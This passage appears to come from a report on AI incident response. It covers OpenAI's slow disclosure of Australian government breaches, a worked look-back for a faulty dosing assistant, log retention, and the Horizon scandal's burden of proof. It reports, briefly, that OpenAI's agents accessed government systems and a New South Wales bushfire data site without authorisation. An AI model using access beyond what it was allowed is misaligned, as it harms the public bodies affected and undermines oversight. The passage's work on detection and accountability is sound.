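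OpenAI said it spent the 30 days after discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a public mailbox for security tips, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A provider can avoid such a delay by agreeing beforehand with each operator whom it will telephone, but that wouldn't have helped here because Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's customer and had no reason to expect a call.

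OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

By then OpenAI had found another case. On 29 September it discovered that its agents had accessed bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June, and it told the state after a 48-hour review. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. KBC links the quick notice to OpenAI's new real-time monitoring, but at least 91 days had passed since the access, so the search of old records is a more likely explanation. OpenAI had cut its reporting time to about two days, but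 it took much longer to detect this case than the first.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced a regulator for AI companies. The planned standards would require companies to notify the government of incidents rapidly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government plans to introduce the law in 2027 but has not decided the deadline for reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a reporting duty and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost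 of a news story. This protection would partly offset companies' incentive not to look for incidents.

### How a look-back works

OpenAI is now using AI to help search 50 petabytes of past records, month by month, going back to November 2025. The search costs more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations so far, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar break-ins in Australia and found none. How reassuring this is depends on how many real break-ins such a search would catch, which Anthropic could estimate by planting test examples in the data.

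A look-back for the dosing assistant would be much smaller. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the fault affects one drug in patients with weak kidneys, about five such patients a day receive the drug, and the hospital group stops the assistant after 90 days.

Staff first have to find out when the failure began. They have probably missed several bad doses before the first one they know of, so it is better to run a known bad case through earlier versions of the software than to rely on that dose's date. If the provider has kept 24 versions, and the fault remained in every version after it appeared, five tests are enough to find the first faulty one, because each test of a middle version halves the remaining range. This doesn't work if the fault came from a changed setting or another system's data, so staff also need a dated list of all such changes.

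The next step is to identify everyone exposed. The assistant handled 180,000 cases in the 90 days. Of these, 18,000 involved patients with weak kidneys, and in 450 of those the patient received the drug. Checking the 450 takes 22.5 hours at three minutes each. If the hospital group didn't know which drug was involved, it would have to check all 18,000, which would take 900 hours.

For each case, a pharmacist works out the right dose from the kidney values the assistant received that day and compares it with the dose the assistant proposed. Rerunning the old software is less reliable because an intermittent fault may not recur. A pharmacist who finds 90% of the 36 bad doses would still miss about four patients. If a second, equally accurate pharmacist independently read all 450 cases, the two together would miss fewer than one on average.

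The hospital group should then rank the affected patients by what it can still do for them. Patients still taking a double dose come first, followed by those who need a blood test or treatment for an injury. For the QRISK2 calculator, the urgent group would be people with falsely low scores who had gone without treatment.

When to notify people depends on how long it takes to check who was affected. Writing to all 450 at once would alarm 414 people without cause, and some might stop taking a drug they need. Since the check takes only about three working days, the hospital group could phone urgent cases as it finds them and write to the others afterwards. If the check would take months, or the records can't show who was affected, it should tell everyone exposed. Kwon's lesson about partial information applies best to an organisation like Services Australia, which can investigate for itself.

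Correcting the records takes time because a wrong dose may also be in a discharge letter or a family doctor's files. European data protection law requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it has shared the data with about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The provider must also remove the wrong doses from any data it uses to retrain the assistant, or the next version may learn them.

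Finally, the hospital group or the provider has to compensate the people who were harmed, and the logs can be decisive in identifying them. Earlier we supposed that patients with weak kidneys would have about 180 serious drug reactions in 90 days without the assistant, and that the assistant caused 36 more. Without records of the doses, each of the 216 patients could show only a 17% chance that the assistant caused the reaction. Under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", all of them would lose, including the 36 whom the assistant had injured. With the records, the hospital group could identify nearly all of the 36.

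### What to record, and for how long

A look-back is possible only if the operator has recorded, for each case, the time, the software version, the inputs as the system received them, the output, and what the user did with the output. The operator also needs a way to contact the person affected. The provider has to keep old versions in a form that still runs. Operators who use a cloud service usually can't keep old versions themselves, so they have to ask for this in the contract.

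The AI Act will require providers and operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is long enough to cover the dosing assistant's 90 days. But if a failure is discovered after two years, logs from the last six months cover only a quarter of the exposed cases, and QRISK2's errors went back seven years. European privacy law also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. An operator could argue that a possible look-back makes keeping the data necessary, but that argument would justify keeping all data forever.

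A practical compromise is to delete bulky and intimate material early and keep a short record for years. For an AI scribe, the clinic could delete the recording of the consultation after checking the note, and keep the draft, the signed note and the software version. However, nobody could later find a remark that the draft left out. For the dosing assistant, the hospital already keeps kidney values in the patient's file, so it needs to add only the proposed dose and the software version. A chatbot provider that lets people ask medical questions without an account cannot contact them individually and can only publish a warning.

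### Horizon and the burden of proof

Compensation depends on someone proving that the system was wrong. With Horizon, the British Post Office's conventional accounting software, the people who had to prove this had the least information. They were sub-postmasters, who ran local branches as self-employed contractors. They had to use Horizon for their accounts and cover any shortfall it showed, so they were both the system's operators and the people it harmed.

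One of them, Lee Castleton, repeatedly called the helpline about unexplained shortfalls at his Yorkshire branch. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 the judge ruled that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He couldn't, and having to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

In criminal cases, the Post Office benefited from a presumption in English law that a computer was working properly. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had worked properly, but Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. After that, a defendant had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution needed to prove that Horizon had worked.

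Sub-postmasters were in a poor position to do this. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, held the list of known errors and the detailed transaction records. Many sub-postmasters recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems. Each sub-postmaster saw only one branch, so only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see the pattern across branches.

Relying on the presumption also confuses how often the software is right overall with how often the shortfalls it reports are real. Suppose, with invented figures, that accounting software creates a false shortfall in 1 of 10,000 monthly branch accounts, and that a manager steals money in 1 of 10,000. The software gets about 99.99% of accounts right, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. If theft were half as common, two-thirds of the accused would be innocent. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that a particular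 anomaly is real, because the rare errors are concentrated among the anomalies.

555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office had settled for £57.75 million, of which the claimants kept about £12 million after costs. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions instead of leaving each person to appeal.

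In July 2025, the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, which covers the human cost and compensation. It found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could produce errors, while the organisation maintained that its data were always accurate. At least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. The inquiry estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress. By June 2025, about 25 years after the first false shortfalls, more than 7,300 of them had received a total of over £1 billion. The inquiry recommended free legal advice for claimants who did not yet have it.

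The presumption has been slower to change. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on it in January 2025 but left it in force. The ministry suggested treating software-generated records differently from ordinary digital material such as text messages. Meanwhile, a defendant still needs information that the other side holds.

Lawyers and engineers including Bev Littlewood, whose work on the limits of testing appeared earlier, proposed a two-stage remedy in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). The party relying on the computer would first disclose its known faults, its error logs and how its owner manages changes. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the computer had worked properly in this case. The main objection is cost, because courts handle computer records every day and nobody disputes most of them. But the first stage should be cheap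 for an organisation that keeps proper logs, which a look-back also needs.

New EU product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, shift the burden of proof in civil cases towards companies. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. The company can rebut this presumption, but it no longer benefits from having kept no records.

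Operators can act before the law requires it. The hospital group could require by contract that, whenever someone disputes a dose, the provider hand over the logs and the list of known faults within a week or accept that the assistant was wrong. It could also require that, when a monitor like Sentri7 flags a nurse for missing drugs, the hospital check the cabinet and the original records, and show the nurse what it found, before treating the flag as evidence of theft.
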